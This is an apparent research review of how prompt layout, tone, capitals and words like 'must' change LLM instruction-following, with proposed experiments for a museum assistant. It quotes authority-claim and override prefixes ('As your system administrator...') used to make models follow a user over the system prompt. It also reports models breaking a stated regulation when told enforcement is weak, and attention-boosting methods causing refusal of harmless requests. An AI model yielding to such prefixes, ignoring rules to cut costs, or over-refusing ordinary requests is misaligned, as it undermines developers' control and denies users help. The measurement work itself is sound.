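Gemini was also the exception when Eliav compared plain text with prose and tables. With 40 rules, its score (the share of rules it followed) was 18.1 percentage points lower for prose than for plain text. With 80 rules, its score was 10.7 points lower for prose and 15.0 points lower for a table. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text scores.

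This result could mean that Gemini treated rules in a paragraph as less binding than rules on separate lines, or that it had more trouble picking each rule out of a dense paragraph. But Eliav read the failed responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like Gemini's private check of its work against the rules, which had leaked into the answer.

A few such failures can lower the average score a lot. If seven or eight of Gemini's 40 prose essays had broken every rule and the rest had matched the plain-text essays, its score would have fallen by about 18 points. The true number was probably higher, because a fragment with no essay in it still passes any rule that bans a word. The museum would still want to avoid a layout that triggers this fault, but the fault doesn't show how strictly Gemini follows a rule in prose when it does write an essay. Eliav didn't establish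 why prose and tables triggered it.

Reading the responses can also reveal compliance that a program missed. Eliav found 43 Qwen responses that contained a valid essay along with leaked planning or a second copy of the essay, and rescored only the essay in each.

### Lists, paragraphs, tables and headings

Other studies do find an advantage for lists, but they change more than the layout. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions that listed their constraints point by point with instructions that worked them into the request. It tested 18 models, counting some twice because they were run both with and without reasoning. Fifteen did better with lists, one did equally well with both, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 did worse. The average score was 57.2% with lists and 52.2% with constraints in the text.

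The two groups contained different instructions, though, because Ye and colleagues assigned each instruction to one pattern at random and then rewrote it. With 400 instructions in each group, one group could have been a few points harder by luck. Rewriting each instruction in both patterns would correct this, but testing more models wouldn't, since every model received the same two groups.

*EffGen* (2026), which describes a system for small models, states that turning paragraphs into bullet points significantly improves instruction-following. But the conversion also shortens the text and reduces each instruction to a verb and its object, so the gain may come from the simpler wording.

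*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that layout can matter. It gave two models a technical document and varied the placement of a rule about how to write certain values, keeping the rule's text identical down to the byte. The models wrote the values as the rule required 19% of the time when the document omitted the rule, 23% when the rule was in a paragraph at the end, and 42% when it was a row in a table. Nearly all of the effect came from one model. The other complied 3% to 6% of the time wherever the rule was.

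Stating the rule in both places produced 34%, less than the table row alone. This is unexpected on either account, since repeating a rule should make it seem more important and draw more attention to it. The test had only 31 items, with three attempts at each, so the drop may be due to chance.

The table row may also have changed what the rule seemed to mean. A rule listed among the properties of a data type looks like part of its definition, whereas a paragraph at the end could be a general remark. Headings can also change a rule's meaning. If the museum puts "Keep replies under 100 words" under the heading "Chat", a reader could reasonably think the limit doesn't apply to letters. The sentence is the same but covers fewer cases, so the two versions are no longer matched instructions. A fair test of headings would use neutral ones such as "Section A".

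Splitting instructions across files is another kind of layout. McMillan kept the rule about marker comments in the main context file and put additional guidance in one or more other files. This made no detectable difference to compliance. The design had an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

### What a number could mean

Numbering often comes with markdown, but it could carry information of its own. A model could take it to mean that the list is complete, that the first rules matter most, that the items should be done in order, or that they all have equal weight. A model that checks its work could also use the numbers to keep its place.

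No published study appears to compare numbered rules with the same rules unnumbered. Eliav doesn't say whether any of the four layouts used numbers. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) rewrites a numbered list of constraints as structured data, but each constraint keeps its number, and the models tested judge responses instead of following the constraints.

There is more evidence about numbers used as labels. Sclar and colleagues found that numbering style was one of the two features that most affected accuracy. Changing "Sentence[I]" and "Sentence[II]" to "Sentence[A]" and "Sentence[B]" raised accuracy on one task from 36.0% to 61.4%. Hua and colleagues report that labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions. In *Prompt Smart, Pay Less*, Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues (2025) sorted travel products into categories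 and found that one automatic method of optimising prompts was sensitive to the format of the category labels. However, a model has to use such labels to give its answer, whereas it can follow "Rule 4" without mentioning the number.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. The museum could write ten rules, each on its own line, and change only what comes before them.

| Before each rule | What the version tests |
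|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| A hyphen | Whether a visible boundary is enough |
| 1 to 10 | Whether numbers add anything to the boundary |
| 1 to 10, in scrambled order | Whether the number matters or only the position |
| 31 to 40 | Whether the model reacts to rules that the numbers imply but the prompt lacks |

The rules would have to stay in the same order in every version, because order may have its own effect, which *Order Matters* (2025) investigates separately. The museum should also repeat the test with several sets of rules and count exceptions for visitors with allergies as well as ordinary compliance.

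The test would have to be large. The museum would need about 1,600 replies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change from a compliance rate of 90%. Most of the differences between markdown and plain text in Eliav's study were smaller than three points.

### When the answer copies the prompt

Markdown in a prompt can also produce markdown in the answer, an effect sometimes called *format echo*. In its guide, Anthropic advises developers who can't get the output style they want to write the prompt in that style, and says that removing markdown from a prompt can reduce the amount in the response. The guide gives no measurements.

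A model could match the format of its prompt without inferring anything about the writer's wishes and without giving any rule more or less attention. Documents usually continue in the style in which they begin, so a network trained to predict text will tend to continue a bulleted prompt with more bullets. But copying can be hard to tell apart from implicature, since a colleague who receives an email in bullet points may also answer in bullet points because the sender seems to like them.

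When an assistant copies the layout of its instructions, it can look as though it is treating them more or less strictly. If the museum writes "Answer in plain paragraphs" as one item in a bulleted list, the assistant may break the rule because it copies the list, even if it takes the rule as seriously as ever. Copied bullets can also make a reply fail a word limit, because a program that counts words by splitting the text at spaces will count the hyphen before each item as a word. A 95-word reply with eight bullets will come out at 103.

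A test of whether models copy a prompt's formatting needs a baseline, because models use markdown without being prompted to. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that a model trained on large amounts of markdown produces structured documents by default. Models also differ in how they use markdown. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which chat model had written a text 73.1% of the time from the markdown alone.

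To test for copying separately, the museum could leave its rules as plain sentences and put only the opening hours in a bulleted list. If the replies then contained more bullets than before, the assistant would probably be copying the list's format, since the layout of a timetable is weak evidence of how the museum wants visitors' questions answered. Compliance with a rule unrelated to formatting, such as a ban on a word, should stay the same.

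### How much layout matters now

In Eliav's study, choosing markdown or plain text appears to make little difference to compliance with 10 to 40 rules, changing the share of rules followed by at most 2.3 points in any of the five models. With more rules, the effect depends on the model. At 160 rules, Qwen 35B's share was almost five points lower with markdown, while Sonnet 5's never differed by more than 1.2 points at any number of rules. These models are smaller or older than the best available, and Eliav measured only compliance, so layout could still affect when a model makes exceptions.

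Layout can matter a great deal when models are given a lot of reference material. Eliav also gave the models facts about an invented universe in the same four layouts and asked questions about them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% correctly in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with plain text and between 81.7% and 86.7% with the other layouts. But at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, scoring 86.7%, compared with 66.7% with markdown. Three-quarters of its markdown errors at that length were refusals to answer for lack of information, so the gap partly reflects how willing the model was to answer.

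The small differences for rules don't rule out either account, because Eliav changed the layout of every rule at once, and both accounts predict a larger effect when one rule stands out. The museum could test this by putting nine of its rules in a paragraph and the word limit on its own line.

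## Testing tone, emphasis and words of obligation

Tone is hard to test with a single easy instruction. If the museum's assistant already follows a rule in 99 replies out of 100, adding "This is urgent" can raise the rate by at most one percentage point. Geng and colleagues therefore use pairs of contradictory instructions. Other researchers have measured tone with jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into breaking its safety rules. Jailbreaks also create a conflict, but the outcome depends on safety training that varies unpredictably between models and versions.

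A conflict test measures only one part of how strictly a model treats an instruction, which is whether the model follows it over a conflicting one. The test doesn't show whether an urgent tone makes the model refuse sensible exceptions or apply a rule to the wrong cases.

### Framing prefixes

Geng and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of instructions. In one pair, the first instruction tells the model to describe a museum's night events emphasizing only their educational value, and the second tells it to emphasize only their entertainment value. They also wrote 400 framing prefixes of 3 to 19 words, sorted into 13 strategies such as urgency, guilt and claims of authority. The prefix always went before the second instruction, and each pair appeared in both orders. Another model sorted the replies by whether they followed the framed instruction, the other one, both or neither. The researchers checked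 200 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.

The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download. Without a prefix, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. As a control, the researchers also used nonsense text ("lorem ipsum") in place of the prefix. The table shows how often each model followed only the second instruction.

| Model | No prefix | Nonsense text | Framing prefix |
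|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 26.6% |

Real prefixes raised compliance with the framed instruction by 43% to 233% compared with nonsense text. The gains varied less across models in percentage points, ranging from 12 to 28. Kimi-K2 had the largest relative gain mainly because its compliance with nonsense text was so low.

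On average, real prefixes raised the figure by 43 points over no prefix, and nonsense text raised it by just over half as much. The Qwen models sometimes copied the nonsense into their replies as a heading, so they may have treated it as the start of a new section. In Mistral-7B, the nonsense mostly helped the other instruction, which the model followed alone in 58% of cases, up from 9%. Extra text of any kind seems to make models less likely to attempt both tasks, and tone seems to have little to do with which one they then follow. A researcher who compared "This is urgent" only with no prefix would overestimate the effect of urgency. They might also conclude that the model had inferred something about the writer, even though nonsense produces much of the same effect and gives no basis for such an inference.

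Geng and colleagues used only ten nonsense strings as a control, and nonsense is unusual in a prompt. An ordinary but irrelevant sentence, such as "This is Tuesday", would be a fairer comparison.

Comparing the strategies with each other partly avoids this problem, because all the prefixes were short. These are averages over the five models for eight of the 13 strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Followed only the framed instruction |
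|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with:" | 63% |
| Claim to be in charge | "As your system administrator, I'm adjusting the settings for this request." | 62% |
| Override command | "Make this the sole focus right now:" | 57% |
| Distress and urgency | "In crisis mode - need help right now with:" | 52% |
| Endorsement by an authority | "This request has executive sponsorship." | 45% |
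| Appeal to virtue | "This is about doing the right thing and helping someone." | 38% |
| Social proof | "Most AI assistants I've tested have been able to do this task." | 26% |
| Hypothetical | "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach:" | 25% |

Social proof and hypotheticals did no better than nonsense, which averaged 26%, so the meaning of a prefix matters. The ranking was also similar across models, with a Kendall's W of 0.84 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Effects of wording and layout have often reversed from one model to the next, so this much agreement is unusual.

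Some of these prefixes change more than the tone. "Make this the sole focus right now" also changes the content, because it means dropping the other instruction. A claim to be the system administrator gives the model a reason to rank one instruction above the other. Reciprocity did best and is closer to pure tone, though even there "now" could suggest that the second request replaces the first. Wording also mattered within strategies. The ten best prefixes won 74% to 85% of the time, while the ten worst won less than 11%.

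### Claims of authority and the system prompt

The same four researchers, with a larger team, had already used conflicting instructions in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Control Illusion* put one constraint in the system prompt, such as at least ten sentences, and its opposite in the user's message, such as fewer than five. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time, but when two conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

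The team then gave three of the models both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, the figures below show how often it was the one from the higher-standing source.

| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
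| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social label scored higher than the system prompt, and the team concludes that such labels influence models more than the system and user roles do. Because the researchers swapped the labels between the two constraints, however, a model that ignored the labels should score about 50%. By that standard, Qwen-7B hardly reacted to the CEO label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only the majority label won in all three models. The results are better evidence that the system prompt had a weak effect on these models than that the CEO label had a strong one.

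Consensus did well here but was among the weakest strategies in the later study, possibly because the sentences made different claims. Here, "90% of surveyed experts" recommended the constraint, while in the later study "most AI assistants I've tested" had only been able to do the task.

The museum wants to know whether a visitor who claims to be its director can override the word limit. Neither study tested such a claim against a rule in a system prompt, so the museum would have to test its own assistant to find out.

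### Politeness and exam scores

Most research on politeness measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The best-known result comes from *Mind Your Tone*, in which Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 questions to GPT-4o in five tones. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. A very polite prompt began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

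They ran each version ten times, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But all ten runs used the same 50 questions, and a gap of four points is only two questions, so another 50 might give a different result. The rude prompts also weren't consistently rude, because every prompt contained the line "Please answer this multiple-choice question."

The effect largely disappeared when the same researchers tested the original questions again. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title as the earlier one, reports that GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. Neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle the first time, scored lowest, at 80.4%.

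The longer paper also used 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattery and threats. Kumar and Dobariya (2026) then repeated that test in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, using prefixes of roughly equal length and telling the models to show their reasoning. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst tone.

| Model | First test | Similar-length prefixes, with reasoning |
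|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2% in the first test but made almost no difference in the second. The researchers had changed both the prefixes and the instructions about reasoning, so it isn't clear which change removed the effect. They suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, but call this speculation.

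In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three other models on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Only four of their 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The largest difference was 3.2 points. Rude prompts mostly did worse, but the results give little evidence that either politeness or insults improve answers.

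Even a large effect on exam scores would be weak evidence of how strictly a model interprets instructions. A wrong answer about anatomy usually comes from missing knowledge or bad reasoning, which have little to do with strictness. A threat could improve a model's answers without making it any less likely to break a word limit.

The second test did include something closer to an instruction, apparently by accident. Its rude prefix told the model not to "give any extra text", while the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the rude prefix, GPT-4o wrote 17% less than with the neutral one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 35% more. These results can't show whether rudeness makes a model more likely to follow a user's request over the system prompt, because the effect of tone can't be separated from the effect of the request. The neutral prefix also asked for brevity ("the single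 letter"), and none of the polite ones did.

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests instead of exam questions. They collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and scored them with eight automatic measures, including coherence and readability. Politeness changed the combined score by up to about 11%, but in no consistent direction. In English, GPT-4o mini did best with plain commands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with friendly requests and Llama 3 with blunt challenges. In Spanish, all five models did best with blunt challenges. None of the eight measures tests whether a reply obeyed a specific rule.

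### "Must", "should" and "requires"

Replacing "must" with "should" changes more than the form of a rule, because it also weakens the rule. A model that follows the "should" version less strictly may be responding correctly to the change in meaning.

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no duty, and asked whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences without these words as deontic, and 98% of those with them. People also reacted to the words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

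The models distinguished less between the words. On average, they judged that there was an obligation in 86% of the everyday sentences with "must", 83% with "ought", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". The low figure for "have to" is odd, since most speakers would consider it stronger than "should".

The models' answers are defensible, although Park and colleagues call the pattern a bias. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" expresses a weak obligation, and a linguist might well call it deontic. The researchers also asked a stricter and more informative question, whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the Korean model Exaone answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. These models apparently didn't take "must" to mean "no exceptions", although some of the others still leaned that way.

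The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has a duty but cannot carry it out, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding words of obligation had little effect, with no consistent direction. These are all judgements about sentences, so they don't show whether a model would itself obey "must" more closely than "should".

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how twelve models behaved as a company's purchasing assistant. The models were told to keep costs down and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The cheapest without one charged $2,800 and also offered better quality and faster delivery. This conflict between a rule and the assistant's job is much like those that real assistants face.

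When the system prompt said that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers, the models chose a certified supplier 98% of the time on average. When it said only that the state "has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", the average fell to 70%. Qwen 3.5 Flash still chose a certified supplier every time, but GLM 4.7 Flash did so in 19% of cases.

The drop is not clear evidence of an effect of commanding language, because the neutral sentence omits what the regulation requires. A model that bought the cheap toner had broken no stated rule. The comparison shows that models differ greatly in how readily they infer an obligation from a hint, but it doesn't test how they respond to two wordings of the same obligation.

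In a more relevant test from the same study, Okamoto and colleagues left the requirement and the word "requires" unchanged but added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, and from 83% to 62% in GLM 4.7 Flash. The other nine models complied at least 84% of the time. The added sentence could suggest that the company sees paying the fine as an option. The models probably didn't overlook the rule, since they mentioned it in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations across the study.

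### Demanding a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tested whether a commanding tone makes models hedge less, using fewer phrases such as "it depends". Three small models answered 100 questions with each of three prompts, giving 900 replies. One prompt invited "any caveats or nuances", one added nothing, and one read "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

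On questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the models averaged 2.38 on a hedging scale from 0 to 4 with the invitation, 1.59 with no addition and 0.43 with the demand. On factual questions they hardly hedged even with no addition, so the demand could not reduce hedging by much.

The measurements are rough. Each model answered each prompt only once, and GPT-4o mini graded all the replies, including its own. A person who scored 100 of them gave exactly the same grade as GPT-4o mini in 67 cases. But a drop of almost two points on a four-point scale is too big for rough grading to explain.

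The bigger problem is that "no qualifiers" is an instruction not to hedge. The models did what the prompt asked, and they might have done the same for "Please answer without qualifiers, if you don't mind." A test of tone would compare those two requests. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 first followed the instruction by answering that eating meat is unethical, then broke it by adding that it had left out the qualifiers at the user's request and that the result was misleading.

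### Capitals, bold type and "IMPORTANT"

Prompt writers often use capitals, but there is very little controlled evidence on whether capitals make a model obey. Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised answers rather than instructions. The capitals drew extra attention from the model, which sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so capitalising an instruction may not improve compliance even if it reliably increases attention.

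An informal test, *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, comes closer. The system prompt told each model to reply only with "42", and the user told it to ignore that and give today's date, either in ordinary type or in capitals. The models that usually obeyed the system prompt followed the user about 2% to 3% more often when the user wrote in capitals. Each model had only ten attempts, so a single reply changes its score by ten percentage points, and an effect this small could easily be chance. If the effect is real, developers might not welcome it, because it helps users override the system prompt.

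*Control Illusion* includes a larger test of emphasis, in which one condition added "You must always follow this constraint" after the constraint in the system prompt. With short instructions, this raised the average rate at which the six models followed the system prompt from 24% to 33%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, while Qwen-7B's barely changed. With longer and more detailed instructions, the average rose from 26% to 31%. Overall, the rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But "always" also implies that the constraint still applies when another instruction conflicts with it, so part of the gain may come from that information.

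The word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues include a cleaner comparison, though it wasn't designed to test emphasis. Two of their sentences are identical except that one begins with "Never" and the other with "Do not". The more emphatic "Never" version scored less than two points higher.

There seem to be no controlled tests of whether bold type or the label "IMPORTANT" affects how closely models follow an instruction. The museum could run one by having test visitors ask for 300-word answers and counting how often the model keeps to the length limit instead when the rule is plain, bold, in capitals, or labelled "IMPORTANT" or "Tuesday". The "Tuesday" label would show whether any extra word has the same effect. If the model kept to the limit 60% of the time with the plain rule, the museum would need about 350 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%.

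### Large effects, small effects and strictness

| What changed | Size of the effect | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| A framing prefix instead of nonsense text | +12 to +28 points | Which of two instructions wins |
| A note that enforcement is weak | 0 to −66 points | Whether a rule gives way to cost |
| "You must always follow this constraint" | +10 points on average (short instructions), +5 (long) | Whether the system prompt beats the user |
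| A user's command in capitals | +2% to 3%, from ten attempts per model | Whether the user beats the system prompt |
| "Never" instead of "Do not" | +2 points | Compliance with a word count |
| Polite or rude tone | Mostly under 3 points, over 10 in two small models | Correct exam answers |
| "Must" and similar words | 2% to 98% in GPT-4o | Whether a sentence expresses an obligation |
| "No qualifiers" instead of an invitation to add caveats | −1.95 on a scale of 0 to 4 | Obedience to two different requests |

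Only the top five rows concern strictness. The large effects among them all come from text that gives the model information about the request, such as who is asking or whether anyone will check. Emphasis that adds no information has shown only small effects so far, in tests too few or too small to be conclusive. All five rows measure only whether a model obeys. Developers have reported that emphatic rules can lead to over-application, but none of these experiments counted how often a model answered an allergy question too briefly or cut a letter short because a rule was in capitals.

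## Experiments that tell the two explanations apart

Suppose the museum puts its word limit in capitals, and the assistant then keeps to the limit more often when visitors ask for longer answers. Both explanations predict this improvement, so it doesn't favor either one. An experiment can tell them apart by changing something that should matter under only one of them.

Experiments also need to rule out two other explanations. The first is *familiarity*. A model may follow a wording more reliably because that wording was common in its training data, which may be true of "exactly N words". The second is *parsing difficulty*. A model may fail to work out what an awkward sentence requires, as DeepSeek Chat seems to have done when it answered "Use no word count except N" with the single word "Jupiter". Neither explanation requires the model to form a view about the writer or to attend less to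 the instruction.

To check for parsing difficulty, the museum can show the model some finished replies and ask which of them satisfy the rule. A model that sorts them correctly under both wordings has understood both. Annotators for Zhan and colleagues rated each sentence for clarity, naturalness, ambiguity and complexity, and a researcher could use such ratings to compare wordings that people find equally easy. The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is a rough measure of its familiarity. A developer could also train a copy of the model to follow one rare wording. If unfamiliarity was the problem, compliance should rise much more for that wording than for other rare ones.

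### Test 1: Cancel the signal

The simplest way to cancel what capitals imply is to add a note telling the model that software capitalised every rule, but this has two faults. A reader who sees ten rules in capitals will probably suspect something like this anyway, so the note adds little. The museum also has to test the note with the rule in ordinary type, to see whether the note itself changes compliance, and in that test the note would be false.

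A different design avoids both faults. Every prompt has ten rules, and exactly one is in capitals. That rule is the word limit in half the prompts and a rule about something else in the other half. Half of each group gets a cancelling note: "Our software picks one rule at random and prints it in capitals." The rest get a neutral note of the same length: "Our software picks one photo at random and prints it in colour." Test visitors then ask for 300 words, and the museum counts how often the model keeps to the word limit instead. All the figures in this table are invented.

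| | Neutral note | Cancelling note, if the model infers | Cancelling note, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in ordinary type | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Limit in capitals | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Effect of capitals | +20 points | +4 points | +20 points |

The *interaction* is the effect of capitals with the neutral note minus their effect with the cancelling note. If the model infers, it is

$$(80 - 60) - (70 - 66) = 16 \text{ points}$$

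so 16 of the original 20 points depended on where the model thought the capitals came from. If attention alone explains the effect, the interaction is (80 − 60) − (80 − 60) = 0. Familiarity and parsing difficulty also predict zero, because the note leaves the rule as familiar and as readable as it was before.

The rise from 60% to 66% also fits the inference explanation. A rule in ordinary type looks less important when another rule is in capitals, and the cancelling note removes that contrast. If the note had merely confused the model, it would probably have lowered both figures.

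An interaction can also appear because compliance is close to 100% and can't rise much further. The museum can check for this by comparing odds instead of percentages. In the inference pattern, capitals multiply the odds that the model follows the limit by 2.7 with the neutral note and by only 1.2 with the cancelling note, so the interaction remains.

Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. The museum would need about 260 replies in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point interaction, compared with about 80 in each of two conditions to detect the original 20-point effect. If the note cancelled only 8 points of the effect, the museum would need about four times as many replies per condition as it would for 16 points.

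A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have drawn the inference and then failed to withdraw it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested for this failure using excerpts from real telephone conversations. In 72% of cases, people accepted what a speaker implied and then became less confident of it after a cancelling remark. The best model did so in only 40%. Trouble with negation may explain some of the models' mistakes, so the museum's note avoids negation. The museum should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the capitals show about the rule. If the answer is "nothing" and the effect of capitals is still 20 points, the case against inference is much stronger.

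### Test 2: Change the supposed writer

Capitals are better evidence that a rule is strict when the writer rarely uses them. Suppose half of all rules are strict. If a careful manager capitalises 80% of strict rules and 5% of the others, a capitalised rule is strict with probability 0.94. If an emphatic manager capitalises 90% of strict rules and 80% of the others, the probability is only 0.53. A model that infers strictness from capitals should therefore follow the careful manager's capitalised rules more strictly.

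Putting some of the manager's earlier emails in the prompt, either in ordinary type or full of capitals, would not tell the two explanations apart. Emails full of capitals would also draw attention away from the rule, so the attention-dilution account predicts the same result.

A better test keeps the emails the same and changes only who sets the word limit. Every prompt would contain five emails full of capitals from Anna and five in ordinary type from Ben, followed by the word limit in capitals. The limit would come from Anna in half the prompts and from Ben in the other half. If the assistant treats capitals as evidence of what the writer wants, it should follow Ben's limit more strictly, because he usually writes in ordinary type. The other explanations predict no difference, since only a name has changed. The museum should also swap the names in half the prompts and run the test with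 the limit in ordinary type, in case the assistant just prefers to obey Ben.

### Test 3: Replace the form with meaningless text

If a phrase works only by standing out or taking up space, meaningless text of the same length should work equally well. In Geng and colleagues' tests of framing prefixes, meaningless text worked less well, as the implicature account predicts. But a model could also have learned to attend more to whatever follows a word like "urgent", without inferring why anyone would write it.

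A fair comparison matches the number of tokens rather than the number of words, because models often split unfamiliar words into several tokens. Alternating case is probably the closest meaningless equivalent to capitals.

The order of the instructions matters too. In a preliminary test by Geng and colleagues, the choice of prefix affected the results much less when the prefix came before the first of two conflicting instructions (a variance of 0.005, against 0.050 before the second), and models attempted both tasks in more than 60% of cases. Coming first doesn't make a request less urgent, so an inference about urgency can't be the whole explanation.

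Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, show that the order of conflicting instructions can have a large effect on which one a model follows. They gave 14 open models such instructions and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When the two lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. Any test that uses conflicting instructions therefore has to include both orders and keep the division into messages the same.

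### Test 4: Cross form with instruction load

On the attention-dilution account, emphasis should help most when the prompt is moderately crowded. Suppose that performance drops only when the relevant text has less than about 35% of the attention, as in one of the small models that Liu measured, and that capitals add 0.5 to each token's attention score. A rule with 60% of the attention would rise to 71%, but it already had enough. A rule with 30% would rise to 41% and cross the threshold. A rule with 5% would rise only to 8% and still fail.

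The implicature account predicts no such peak if the museum always capitalises one rule in ten, because capitals are then equally rare however many rules there are. This prediction isn't firm, because a reader given 100 rules may decide that it can't follow them all and so prioritise those in capitals.

The museum must also separate the effects of the number of rules and the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues did this for the number of items a model had to process. They kept that number fixed and added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised the average item length from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates barely changed. The museum could similarly compare 50 rules with 10 rules padded to the same total length.

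Eliav varied both the number of rules and their placement, and estimated the number at which compliance starts to drop sharply. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, that number was about 82 when the rules were in the system prompt and 46 when they were in the user's message. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose slightly, from 98 to 104. Gemini might give rules in a user's message less attention, or it might treat them as less binding than rules from a developer. Even a clear interaction between placement and the number of rules can therefore have two explanations.

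### Test 5: Look for over-application

If the assistant takes capitals to mean "no exceptions", it will probably give short answers even to visitors with allergies, and it may start to shorten letters too. An assistant that has lost track of the limit can't make these mistakes, so applying the limit too widely seems to be evidence that the assistant is inferring what is wanted from the capitals.

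Capitals are supposed to increase attention, though, and too much attention can also cause over-application. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, describe SpotLight, a method that ensures chosen instructions get at least a set share of the model's attention. They told models to refuse requests on certain harmful topics and answer everything else. As they raised the share, models refused more of the harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as how to "blow up on social media". With an older method, PASTA, two models refused every harmless request.

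Long-winded wording gives a clearer test. If the model treats wordiness as a sign of doubt, both explanations predict that such wording should weaken a rule, but they predict different failures. If the model infers that the manager is unsure, it should break the limit mainly where an exception makes sense, as with the allergy questions. If it attends less to the limit, the extra failures should also appear in replies about opening hours, where nobody needs more than 100 words.

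If the museum used an open model, it could also compare capitals with a direct increase in attention. It would raise the attention on a rule in ordinary type until, on ordinary questions, the assistant followed it as often as it followed the capitalised rule. If the assistant still over-applied the capitalised rule more than the one in ordinary type, the capitals must have some effect besides drawing attention.

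### Test 6: Ask the model how binding the rule is

For each of 20 or more wordings of the rule, the museum asks the model how likely the writer would be to accept a 120-word reply. In a separate conversation, it gives the model the rule to follow. If the model acts on an inference, its ratings should match its compliance. The attention-dilution account does not predict a match, because asking about a rule directs the model's attention to it, however the rule is worded. The ratings could then be almost the same for all the wordings even if compliance varied a great deal.

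A match between how a model rates an instruction's form and how it responds wouldn't prove much on its own, because the model might have learned both what capitals usually mean and a separate habit of attending to them. A mismatch could show that the model recognises the signal but doesn't act on it. Okamoto and colleagues found large differences between models when they changed the verb in a regulation. GPT-OSS complied every time with all seven verbs. Grok complied in 92% to 100% of cases with "expects", but in 0% to 92% with "encourages", depending on how the prompt described enforcement. These verbs differ in content as well as form, but GPT-OSS could still easily rate "encourages" as weak and obey it anyway.

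### Measuring and changing attention

Researchers can also examine the internals of an open model. Liu first found the eight attention heads that attended most to the relevant sentence in a short text. In longer texts, Liu then added up the attention these heads gave the relevant sentence at the point just before the model answered. After accounting for this total, the number of conflicting sentences explained at most another four percentage points of the variation in loss. The conflicting sentences therefore seem to have increased loss mostly by drawing attention away from the relevant sentence, or through something that varies with that attention.

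The same analysis would work for capitals. If capitals still predicted compliance among replies in which the rule got equal attention, attention would not be the full explanation. The measure could also miss relevant attention, since other heads may matter more for instructions than for finding a fact.

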